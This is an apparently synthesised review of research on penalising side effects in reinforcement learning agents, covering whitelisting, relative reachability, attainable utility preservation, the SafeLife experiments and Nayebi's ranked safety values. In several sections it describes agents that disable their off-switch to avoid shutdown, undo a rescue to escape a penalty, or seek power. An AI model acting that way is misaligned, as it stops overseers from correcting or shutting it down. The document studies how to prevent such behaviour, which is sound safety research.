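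$$D(z_1,z_2)=\min_{(z_{\text{start}},\,z_{\text{end}})\in W}\bigl[d(z_1,z_{\text{start}})+d(z_2,z_{\text{end}})\bigr]$$

where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the space has two dimensions, colour and damage, and the only permitted change turns an undamaged red tile at $(0,0)$ into an undamaged blue one at $(1,0)$.

| Change | From | To | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a red tile blue | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
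| Paint an orange-red tile blue | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| Smash a red tile | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Scuff a red tile very slightly | (0, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1.00 |

The orange-red tile shows the advantage over classes, since the agent can paint it for a small penalty even though the tile has no entry of its own. The scuff shows a flaw in the formula, because a barely visible mark gets ten times the penalty for repainting the orange-red tile just because it looks nothing like the permitted change. Turner, who offered the formula as one possibility, pictures each permitted change as a one-way wormhole. A traveller going a short distance can walk instead, which suggests that the penalty should be the smaller of $D$ and the direct distance $d(z_1,z_2)$. The penalty is then 0.01 for the scuff and 1 for smashing the tile.

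This version still depends on which things the network represents as similar. If a green light lies close to a red one in the latent space because they look alike, switching between them will incur only a small penalty, even if it causes a crash. Turner reported no experiment with this version and called for more research on whether distances in a latent space match people's sense of how different two things are.

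### Harm that changes no object's class

Passing a magnet over a hard drive can destroy years of work without turning the drive into a different kind of object. Turner conceded that whitelisting would therefore not penalize this, and that he didn't know how to represent the information on the drive sensibly, even in a latent space.

Moving objects raises a similar difficulty. A commenter proposed a separate category for objects that an agent may handle as long as they keep their function, such as a book that must stay legible and within reach. Turner replied that "out of reach" depends on who is reaching and from where, and that many worrying movements would lead to an unlisted change anyway. Sending people into space without protection, for instance, would soon change their class. The commenter answered that people often drop things where nobody can get them back, which does harm without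 damaging anything. Turner said he hadn't thought of this and was inclined to leave it to the agent's main objective. That only works if the objective already includes the inconvenience to other people, in which case the inconvenience isn't a side effect.

Another commenter asked how avoiding side effects could help with a task such as making money, which is bound to have many effects. An AI system might build and sell useful gadgets or ones that may catch fire, and in both cases it turns parts into gadgets. A recogniser with a "fire hazard" class could distinguish the two, but the designer would have to know to include that class.

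### Lost keys and locked rooms

In 2019 Turner argued against the idea behind his own proposal. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gives readers three minutes to find cases where change in object identity does not match people's sense of impact. His examples include losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical university test, going blind, and taking a pill that makes murder seem acceptable.

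Lost keys are still keys, and a person locked in a room is still a person. If the whitelist uses classes like "keys" and "person", the penalty is zero in both cases, even though the prisoner can no longer go to work, buy food or visit anyone. A log burning in a fireplace does change class, from log to ash, but nobody minds. So a change of class is neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to matter to someone. In his later work on impact, Turner replaced object change with attainable utility.

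Adding attributes and relations, such as "within the owner's reach", would make the object-based description richer, but it wouldn't show which changes are important. Lost keys would then register as a change, but so would a lost receipt that the owner was about to throw away. To tell which of the two matters, a designer has to know that the owner wants to open the front door and has no use for the receipt.

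The exercise therefore refutes object change as a definition of impact, but objectives may still need to refer to objects. The goal of opening the front door refers to a door and, indirectly, to keys. Turner's account also needs a vocabulary of this kind. In his notes to the essay, he says that an ontology will do as long as it can represent what a person cares about and isn't "ridiculous"; his example of a ridiculous one treats everything as a single state. He adds that an event can feel impactful only if something differs physically, though most physical differences do not matter.

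Whitelisting did have a practical advantage over measuring impact through people's goals, because a supervisor can show a robot which changes are acceptable without explaining what anyone wants. One reader of the 2019 essay objected that an AI system would need to understand human values and concepts in detail before it could tell whether an action affected people's ability to get what they want. Another replied that slightly wrong goals might do much less damage in an impact measure than in the system's main objective. Turner agreed, and said that the approach he found most promising would not require learning people's values at all.

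## Random goals over every state in small gridworlds

Someone has to choose the object classes for whitelisting and the variables for Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. Two groups of researchers tried to avoid both choices. They measured an agent's impact by what it could still reach or achieve, counting every state of the environment equally, and their agents did well in small gridworlds. These results are the best evidence that an impact measure can work without chosen features.

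### Keeping states reachable

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier methods based on state features as promising but not general, because somebody has to supply the features. The paper's own measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

If the quickest route from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $N$ steps, the reachability $\rho(x,y)$ is $\gamma^N$. It is 0 if there is no route. (Where chance plays a part, $\rho$ is an average.) The measure compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $b$, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

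$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(\rho(b,y)-\rho(s,y),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. Each term is the loss of access to one state, and a gain counts as zero.

An older measure depends only on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state. It fails in a level called Box, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The quick route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting position, so both get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, since the agent loses every state in which the box is anywhere else.

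Krakovna and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs. The agent pushed the box into the corner with the older measure, whichever baseline they used, but behaved almost perfectly with relative reachability. However, they tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each level, picking the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer would not have that measure in a new environment.

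### Vases and dry leaves

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose that in the living room with thirty yes/no facts, the robot can reverse any change except breaking the vase or crushing one of several dry leaves on the floor. Breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable, so if we ignore travel time by setting $\gamma=1$, the penalty is 1/2. Crushing a leaf also makes half of them unreachable, so it gets the same penalty.

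The losses also overlap. After the robot has crushed ten leaves, only 1/1,024 of the states are still reachable, and breaking the vase then adds just 1/2,048 to the penalty, so the robot has almost no reason to spare it. The same arithmetic weakens the claim that relative reachability reflects the size of the damage. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them.

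Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value access to some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. The living room would need over a billion weights, unless the weights depended on a few features such as "vase intact".

The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other state. A level with 600 states has about 360,000 pairs, and each additional yes/no fact doubles the number of states and so quadruples the number of pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and propose using a set of representative states instead.

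### Preserving attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent $n$ auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could do at each of them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most it can expect to score on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The average change is

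$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

Turner and colleagues divide this by the average of $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so that the units of the goals don't matter, and multiply the result by a strength $\lambda$. (They write sums instead of averages, but the $n$ cancels.) The agent maximises its task reward minus this penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, "box on the mat" and "robot at the window", and the agent can push the box into the corner or to the side. The numbers below are invented.

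| | Do nothing | Push into corner | Push to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, box on the mat | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Attainable utility, robot at the window | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| Divided by 0.55 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Penalty with $\lambda=0.67$ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The side route lowers the agent's penalties on this step by 0.34. If it delays a task reward of 1 by two steps, the discount factor Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, reduces that reward by only 0.008. The agent therefore pushes the box to the side, even if the designer wants neither goal.

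The division also gives $\lambda$ an upper limit. In most of Turner and colleagues' levels, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the value of every auxiliary goal drops to zero and the scaled change is 1. Finishing the task is then worth $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. They suggest that a designer could lower $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful. That looks safer than Armstrong and Levinstein's search for $\mu$, although the evidence comes only from small gridworlds.

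### Which inaction, and why gains count

The penalty depends on the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the agent's situation. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent becomes clingy in Turner's earlier sense. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability with this baseline in a level called Sushi, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, and found that the agent took the dish off the belt.

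Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent never acted fixes this but creates another problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. In the world without the agent the vase breaks, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

Turner and colleagues use what they call the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent may receive a penalty for rescuing the vase, but afterwards the rescued vase is part of the default, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty but putting it back does.

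They also penalise gains in attainable utility, because designers need to be able to correct the agent. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling its off-switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all change can impede the agent in making desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

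Comparing only one step ahead makes the penalty for disabling the off-switch too small. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility is about the same either way. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 before scaling instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor. Their full method compares acting and then waiting for several steps with waiting throughout, because an agent that leaves the switch alone is off by the end of the wait.

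### Five levels and random goals

For the experiments they drew the auxiliary goals at random, giving every state of the level an independent score between 0 and 1. These goals contain no information about boxes, people or switches. The agent earned 1 for its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 from its score, without showing the agent, if it caused the side effect that the level tested for:

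- In Options, the agent can wedge a box in a corner.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person, who then disappears.
- In Correction, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is moving towards a person.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
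|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| One-step comparison, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Baseline of never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

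Every change to the full method made it fail at least one level. The relative reachability agent compared the results of its actions with never acting and was penalized only for losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five levels with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The table therefore supports those two choices, but it does not show that random goals work better than counting states. The full method also planned with a perfect model of each level, which a household robot would not have.

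The experiments used thirty auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later essay about them, reports that using fewer goals worsened results most on the Options level, which had significantly more states than the other levels. The Correction level had only about 19 states.

Turner and colleagues attribute the small number to goals being correlated, since an action that ruins one plan tends to ruin many others. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal account of this when he wrote the paper, and that looking for one led him to the theorem about power.

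As a rough example, suppose a level has twenty states, the agent can move freely among them, and one action puts ten of them permanently out of reach. The best of twenty random scores is 20/21 on average, or 0.952, and the best of ten is 10/11, or 0.909. Attainable utility therefore falls by about 4.5%, so with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty is 0.03, nearly four times the loss from a two-step detour. A single goal has a 1/2 chance of showing no loss, because its best state may be one of the ten that remain. With five goals, the chance that none of them shows a loss is 1/32.

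In a world with a billion states, both averages would be almost 1 and the penalty would be almost zero, which is one reason uniform random goals fail in large environments. The penalty also depends only on the number of states lost, so crushing a leaf and breaking a vase still receive the same penalty.

### Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

The same idea underlies Turner's claim, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, that people judge an event by what they can achieve afterward, not by how much it changes the state of the world. One of Turner's examples is rearranging stars that nobody will ever be able to reach, which changes the state enormously but matters to nobody. The lost keys that whitelisting failed to handle are the reverse case, since losing them barely changes the state but matters a lot to their owner.

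Turner says his earlier mistake was to ask which things have a large impact and then answer an easier question, how different two states of the world are. He now thinks researchers should ask why people feel that something is a big deal. One reader would have preferred to start with situations in which an AI system might do harm and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that discussing test cases before knowing what one wants can mix up separate concerns, since people may demand a behaviour from a low-impact agent only because safe agents usually show it.

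Turner's concession that the ontology can't be "ridiculous" may let features back in.

If an ontology treats everything as a single state, every goal gives the same score whatever the robot does, so the penalty is always zero. An ontology that records only whether the floor is clean would also miss a broken vase. An acceptable ontology must therefore distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, and do the same for every other feature the person cares about. Complete world states meet this minimum level of detail, so the gridworld experiments could use them without anyone knowing which features matter.

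Too much detail causes a different problem. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Turner that in a world with an atmosphere, side effects should be expressed in terms of temperature and pressure rather than the position of every molecule. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives a random score to every arrangement of the molecules in the living room. The robot cannot steer the air into a particular arrangement. Whatever it does, the air could end up in any of a vast number of arrangements, whose scores average about 0.5. The robot can therefore expect about the same score on every goal whether the vase is intact or broken, so the penalty is again close to zero, even though this ontology leaves nothing out. The problem didn't arise in the gridworlds because the agent could steer towards particular states.

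Turner answered that he would want goals of a similar type to a useful main objective, which would divide the world into objects and features. He would not want goals about the whole state, including temperature and pressure. Filan then suggested that, roughly, the method needs humans to specify the kind of variables, or the level of objects, that rewards should describe. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as stopping a robot from breaking things. For an AI system powerful enough to take control from people, he thought the main danger was the system seeking power rather than breaking vases. Turner's advice on choosing auxiliary goals therefore favors features, although the note about ridiculous ontologies only rules out descriptions that are too coarse.

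### Whose abilities

The reader who objected that Turner's account requires detailed knowledge of human values and concepts also argued that an AI system without that knowledge would either do nothing or make many mistakes. A system with it would already have learned human values, so it was unclear to the reader what an impact measure would add to safety.

Attainable utility preservation avoids the first half of the dilemma by measuring what the robot can achieve rather than what people can. Filan asked on AXRP why that should help, since the trouble with a broken vase is that its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, because they can give it the right goal later and it will be able to carry it out.

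This depends on the robot's abilities being a reasonable guide to people's, and Turner granted that they aren't always. If the robot moves its owner's keys to a high shelf that only it can reach, the penalty is tiny because the robot can put them back in a few seconds, but the owner can't leave the house without its help. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that such methods protect the agent's own options. A note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021 says that damage near a robot changes its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, but effects on the other side of the world may not.

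Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure with no information about human values probably can't be useful. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but they would if it were a special kind. She suggested that human preferences could inform the representation the measure is defined on, the weights it gives to different options, or both. She wasn't certain this would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's objective easier for people to interpret.

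### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. If it has broken the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. Their agent earns an auxiliary reward for how well it could do a future task that it doesn't yet know. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely:

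$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i V_i(s)$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps to goal state $i$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, since the agent treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at each step.

This reward alone would make the agent take food away from a hungry person, because future tasks may involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent is rewarded for a task only if both could complete it. If the agent could reach a state in three steps and the imaginary agent would need five, the reward is $\gamma^5$. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments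 this removes any incentive to interfere.

They also show that in such environments the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It therefore still assigns the leaf as much value as the vase. It also doesn't discourage gains, so it probably wouldn't stop an agent from disabling its off-switch, though they did not test this. They leave learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback to later work.

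Running the default policy from the start is a deliberate departure from Turner's baseline, which runs it from the previous step. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it means to close it. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Turner added on AXRP that his method could even penalise closing the door, because saving the vase changes attainable utility again, and he had no clean solution.

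The experiments again used gridworlds. In the two Soko-coin levels, the agent has to collect two or three coins among an equal number of boxes, and it can push boxes where it can't retrieve them. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, so after the first coin, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start has no more reward to lose by trapping boxes. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode, counting interference in Sushi and side effects elsewhere.

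| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, default policy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no default policy, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, default policy, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

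The exact method had no side effects in any level it could run. Krakovna and colleagues set $\beta$ without using a hidden score, by choosing the highest value at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The last two rows come from a small neural network that estimated the value of each future task from a sample of states the agent had visited. Compared with no auxiliary reward, the network version prevented 88% of the side effects in Vase, 78% in Box, 74% with two coins and 65% with three.

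## SafeLife: one learned feature as the auxiliary goal

The gridworlds in which random goals worked had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. They had to replace goals that score every state independently with a single goal, which rewards the agent according to one number that a neural network had learned to compute from the screen.

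### A game with fragile patterns

SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and every other cell stays as it is. A two-by-two block of living cells is stable. If an agent removes one cell from the block and moves away, that cell comes back to life, but if the agent removes two, the remaining two die.

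The agent can move, create a living cell next to itself or destroy one. In "append" tasks it earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas, and in "prune" tasks for removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley, who designed the game (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019), wanted to see whether an agent could learn to leave these patterns alone without being told to. They consider a training penalty that singles out green cells to be cheating, because designers usually can't list every possible side effect.

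Only the hidden side-effect score treats green cells specially. It compares where they are after the agent finishes with where they would have been without the agent. The difference is measured as an earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares counts as 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell counts as 1. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so Wainwright and Eckersley average each arrangement over a further 1,000 steps. An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4, by Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb.

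### Why uniform random goals fail

In the gridworlds, the agent learned how well it could do at each auxiliary goal by filling in a table, which required visiting the same states many times. A SafeLife agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, which could show $2^{625}$ arrangements, or about $10^{188}$, even if every cell were only alive or dead. Wainwright and Eckersley note that in levels with random events, nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

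A neural network can do without a table because it estimates the value of a new state from similar states it has already seen. This works only if similar states tend to have similar values. When a goal gives every state an independent random score, changing a single cell leads to an unrelated score. If the agent practises such a goal for a million steps and never sees the same state twice, it learns a million scores out of $10^{188}$, and its best guess for any other state is the average, 0.5. It will expect about the same total from every action, so the penalty will consist mostly of estimation errors.

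Turner and colleagues describe this as a problem of extreme sample complexity, meaning the agent would need an infeasible amount of experience. They did not test this by training a SafeLife agent on such goals, but the argument relies almost entirely on counting.

A goal that depends on a feature avoids the problem. If the score were the number of living cells on the screen, removing one cell would change it only slightly, and a network could learn the pattern from a small sample of states. But somebody has to choose the feature, and a designer who chose "number of green cells" would be telling the agent which cells to leave alone.

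### Compressing the screen to one number

Turner and colleagues used an autoencoder to find the feature. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder redraws the picture from the code. Training adjusts both networks to make the redrawn picture as close as possible to the original. Because the code is much shorter than the picture, it can hold only the information that helps most with redrawing. If a thousand photographs of a room differ mainly in brightness, a one-number code will probably track the brightness.

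The SafeLife experiments used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a small range of codes for each picture instead of a single code. The decoder is trained to redraw the picture reasonably well from any code in that range, so nearby codes usually represent similar pictures.

The full method has three phases:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, spread over eight levels. The autoencoder trains on the resulting screens, with a code of one number.
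2. This number becomes the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, another network learns how much of it the agent can expect to collect after each possible action. This is the Q-network.
3. The Q-network stays fixed, and the agent trains for 3.9 million steps on its task. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes its attainable total of the auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing for one step.

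The penalty's strength $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during the third phase, so the agent can first learn the task and then learn to do it with less damage. If the penalty is too strong too early, the agent stops acting. The encoder receives a shrunken greyscale image of the screen, so it cannot directly single out green.

Nobody wants the agent to make the code large or small. The code is useful only if destroying a pattern changes how much of the auxiliary reward the agent could still collect. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty is small for changes that the agent can easily undo. Suppose the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other in at most $k$ steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states then differ by at most

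$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With their discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 1.97 for $k=2$, while an irreversible change could make a difference of up to 33.3. If an agent can push a crate back in two steps, its penalty for moving the crate is therefore at most 6% of the largest possible penalty. The proof assumes that the attainable utilities are known exactly, but the SafeLife agent has only its network's estimates of them.

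### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no penalty. They trained both with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained several agents on each set. The table gives the penalised agent's results relative to those of the agent without a penalty.

| Task | What the agent does | Side effects | Reward |
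|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Builds grey patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Removes red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Builds grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Builds grey patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

On append-spawn, the penalised agent also took 67% as long to finish as the unpenalised agent. On append-still it was slower, taking about 780 steps per episode compared with 472.

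The best figure, 27.8%, comes from append-still-easy, the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned the method's settings. They used the same settings on the other tasks, which is a fairer test than tuning the penalty separately for each level, as the gridworld study did. But the 27.8% seems unstable. When they reran the default settings on append-still-easy in a later comparison, the agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent. They report that results depend heavily on which levels the generator produces.

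They also tested a much simpler penalty, which counts how many cells differ from the start of the level, whatever their colour. It prevented more side effects than the learned code did on prune-still-easy and append-still, and it also did well on append-still-easy, but it earned less reward on all three. Almost nothing in these levels changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to the hidden score. On append-spawn, where the spawners keep changing cells, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. The learned code therefore has its clearest advantage in levels that change by themselves.

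Another comparison replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values on the shrunken screen. On prune-still-easy this was no better than no penalty, and on append-still it did slightly worse than the learned code. The paper contradicts itself about append-spawn. It describes the random projection as doing extremely poorly in one sentence, but in another as matching the learned code on reward and preventing 48% of the side effects. The discussion section is consistent with the second description.

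If the second account is right, a random, untrained feature achieved much of the benefit on the task with the least predictable levels. Like the learned code, a random projection gives nearly the same reward to two screens that differ in one cell. That smoothness may matter more than anything specific the autoencoder learned about the game.

### New levels and longer codes

In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, so a low side-effect score could come partly from what the agent had learned about those particular levels.

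Another experiment on append-still-easy trained agents on 8, 16, 32 or unlimited levels. In the unlimited setting, every episode takes place in a new level. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but in each setting even the worst version of the method had fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. The unlimited setting is the closest the study comes to testing on new levels, though they all came from the same generator.

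The experiment also tested longer codes, of 16 and 64 numbers, with each auxiliary goal a random weighted sum of the code's numbers. For most numbers of levels, longer codes went with more side effects. The exception was a 16-number code with unlimited levels, which showed the potential to reduce side effects significantly without lowering reward. With a one-number code, the agent earned less reward as the number of levels grew.

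Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested agents on 100 SafeLife levels that the agents had not trained on. The method first trains a safety agent that has no task and learns only to avoid side effects. A second agent then learns the task, with a penalty when its action probabilities differ from the safety agent's. A safety agent trained on levels for one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training, and those agents did about as well as agents trained with a side-effect penalty subtracted directly from the reward.

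However, the safety agent learns from the side-effect signal that SafeLife supplies at every step. The result therefore shows that agents can reuse what they learn about side effects across tasks, but not that they can learn it without someone defining side effects first. Miret and colleagues also kept the version of each agent that scored best on the 100 test levels, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too good.

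### Explanations still to test

The gridworld level Options required about five auxiliary goals, but one was enough in the much larger SafeLife. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for almost every goal. They did not measure how strongly attainable utilities correlate across goals.

Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. But this comparison may be weak evidence about whether more varied goals help. The researchers changed the number of goals but kept the code at one number, so every auxiliary goal was a positive multiple of that number. The extra goals therefore required training more networks without measuring anything new.

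They have better evidence about longer codes. Their learning curves show that the Q-network had more trouble learning goals based on longer codes, so they presume its estimates were worse. Their explanation for the results with many levels is more speculative. A single number may not be able to describe so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy.

The penalised agent also learned its task surprisingly fast. On append-still-easy, it began task training 1.1 million steps later than the unpenalised agent but caught up by step 2.5 million. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour during training. Shaping normally requires information about the task, which the autoencoder lacked, and they ran no experiment to test the idea. Turner also had no explanation for why the method did so much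 better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task.

One reader asked whether the autoencoder or attainable utility contributed more to the result, and suggested dropping the Q-network and penalising the difference between the codes of the next states. The reader doubted that this would work in SafeLife, where a small change can take many steps to grow into a large one. The 2020 study does not include this experiment, which would separate the effect of the chosen feature from the effect of the measure built on it.

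### What the code can miss

Another reader objected that an autoencoder will probably drop small changes that matter a lot. In a world with many people, it may not record whether one of them has died. If a person takes up a thousandth of a picture, leaving that person out hardly affects how well the decoder can redraw the rest. The attainable utility of the code would then hardly change if the person died, so the agent could kill them with almost no penalty.

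Turner replied that he did not understand the autoencoder well enough to predict what it would do in such a case, though he expected smaller changes in attainable utility to be harder to detect. He thought damage far from the robot, say a mile away, would be a bigger problem because it might not affect the robot's own abilities. SafeLife hardly tests this, because its agent can only create or destroy cells right next to it.

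Wainwright and Eckersley raise another problem with comparing every action to doing nothing. If the agent is driving a car, doing nothing means taking its hands off the wheel, which may cause an accident if the agent treats it as the least disruptive choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no action that does nothing.

The method also does not limit damage during training. For its first 1.1 million steps, the agent acts at random or pursues the code without any penalty. A household robot trained this way would have to learn in simulation, or it would break the vases before it learned to preserve them.

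In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) suggests choosing a few auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products with factory equipment. They would keep the Q-network from each stage and use all of them in the penalty when the agent starts a more ambitious job. The penalty would then discourage the agent from breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, and the designers wouldn't have to list the separate ways of doing each. This would answer the objection about small changes for anything the designers thought of as a task. Turner presents the idea as speculation and reports no test of it.

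### Low impact as one of five ranked values

Turner argued for preserving the robot's own abilities, assuming that people could still correct it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) combines the two requirements in a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate utility functions, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task.

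The low-impact function adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the whole state. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before it acts and $b'$ its beliefs afterwards. Suppose there are $k$ auxiliary utilities $u_i$, each between 0 and 1, and write $\bar u_i(b)$ for the value of $u_i$ that the agent expects under beliefs $b$. The penalty is the average change in these expected values:

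$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar u_i(b')-\bar u_i(b)\right|}{k}$$

Each $u_i$ is formally a function of the complete hidden state, but Nayebi's examples depend only on small parts of it, such as whether the off-switch works or the power supply is intact. Suppose these are the only two auxiliary utilities, and an action lowers the probability of a working switch from 0.99 to 0.60 while leaving the power supply alone. The penalty is then $0.39/2$, or about 0.20.

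This penalty compares expected utilities, while the SafeLife penalty compares how well the agent could do if it tried. A feature such as "the off-switch works" partly makes up for the difference, because it already describes what people could do. But as with Turner's whitelist, an agent can incur the penalty just by learning something, such as that the switch was already broken.

Nayebi enforces the order of priority through the weights. Let $B$ be the largest size of the task utility, $\alpha_4$ the weight on low impact and $\alpha_5$ the weight on the task. The condition for low impact is

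$$\alpha_4\,|c_{\min}|>2B\,\alpha_5$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is a penalty between 0 and 1. Any change with at least that penalty then costs more than the task could ever pay. With $B=1$ and $|c_{\min}|=0.1$, low impact needs more than twenty times the weight of the task. A smaller change may still be worth its price to the agent.

Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, an agent that makes a single decision will wait for approval whenever it can, tell the truth and minimise the low-impact penalty. The proofs don't depend on a particular choice of auxiliary utilities, so a designer can't use them to decide which features to include. If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly, the chance of failure grows in proportion to the error.

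A second theorem extends the guarantee to many decisions, but its conditions are very restrictive. They require the difference $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$ to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the five weights (with the task weight multiplied by $B$). This difference is always less than $\alpha_4$, and the sum is always more than $4\alpha_4$ because the weights decrease down the list. The conditions can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, but the SafeLife agents used 0.97. With a discount factor of 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one.

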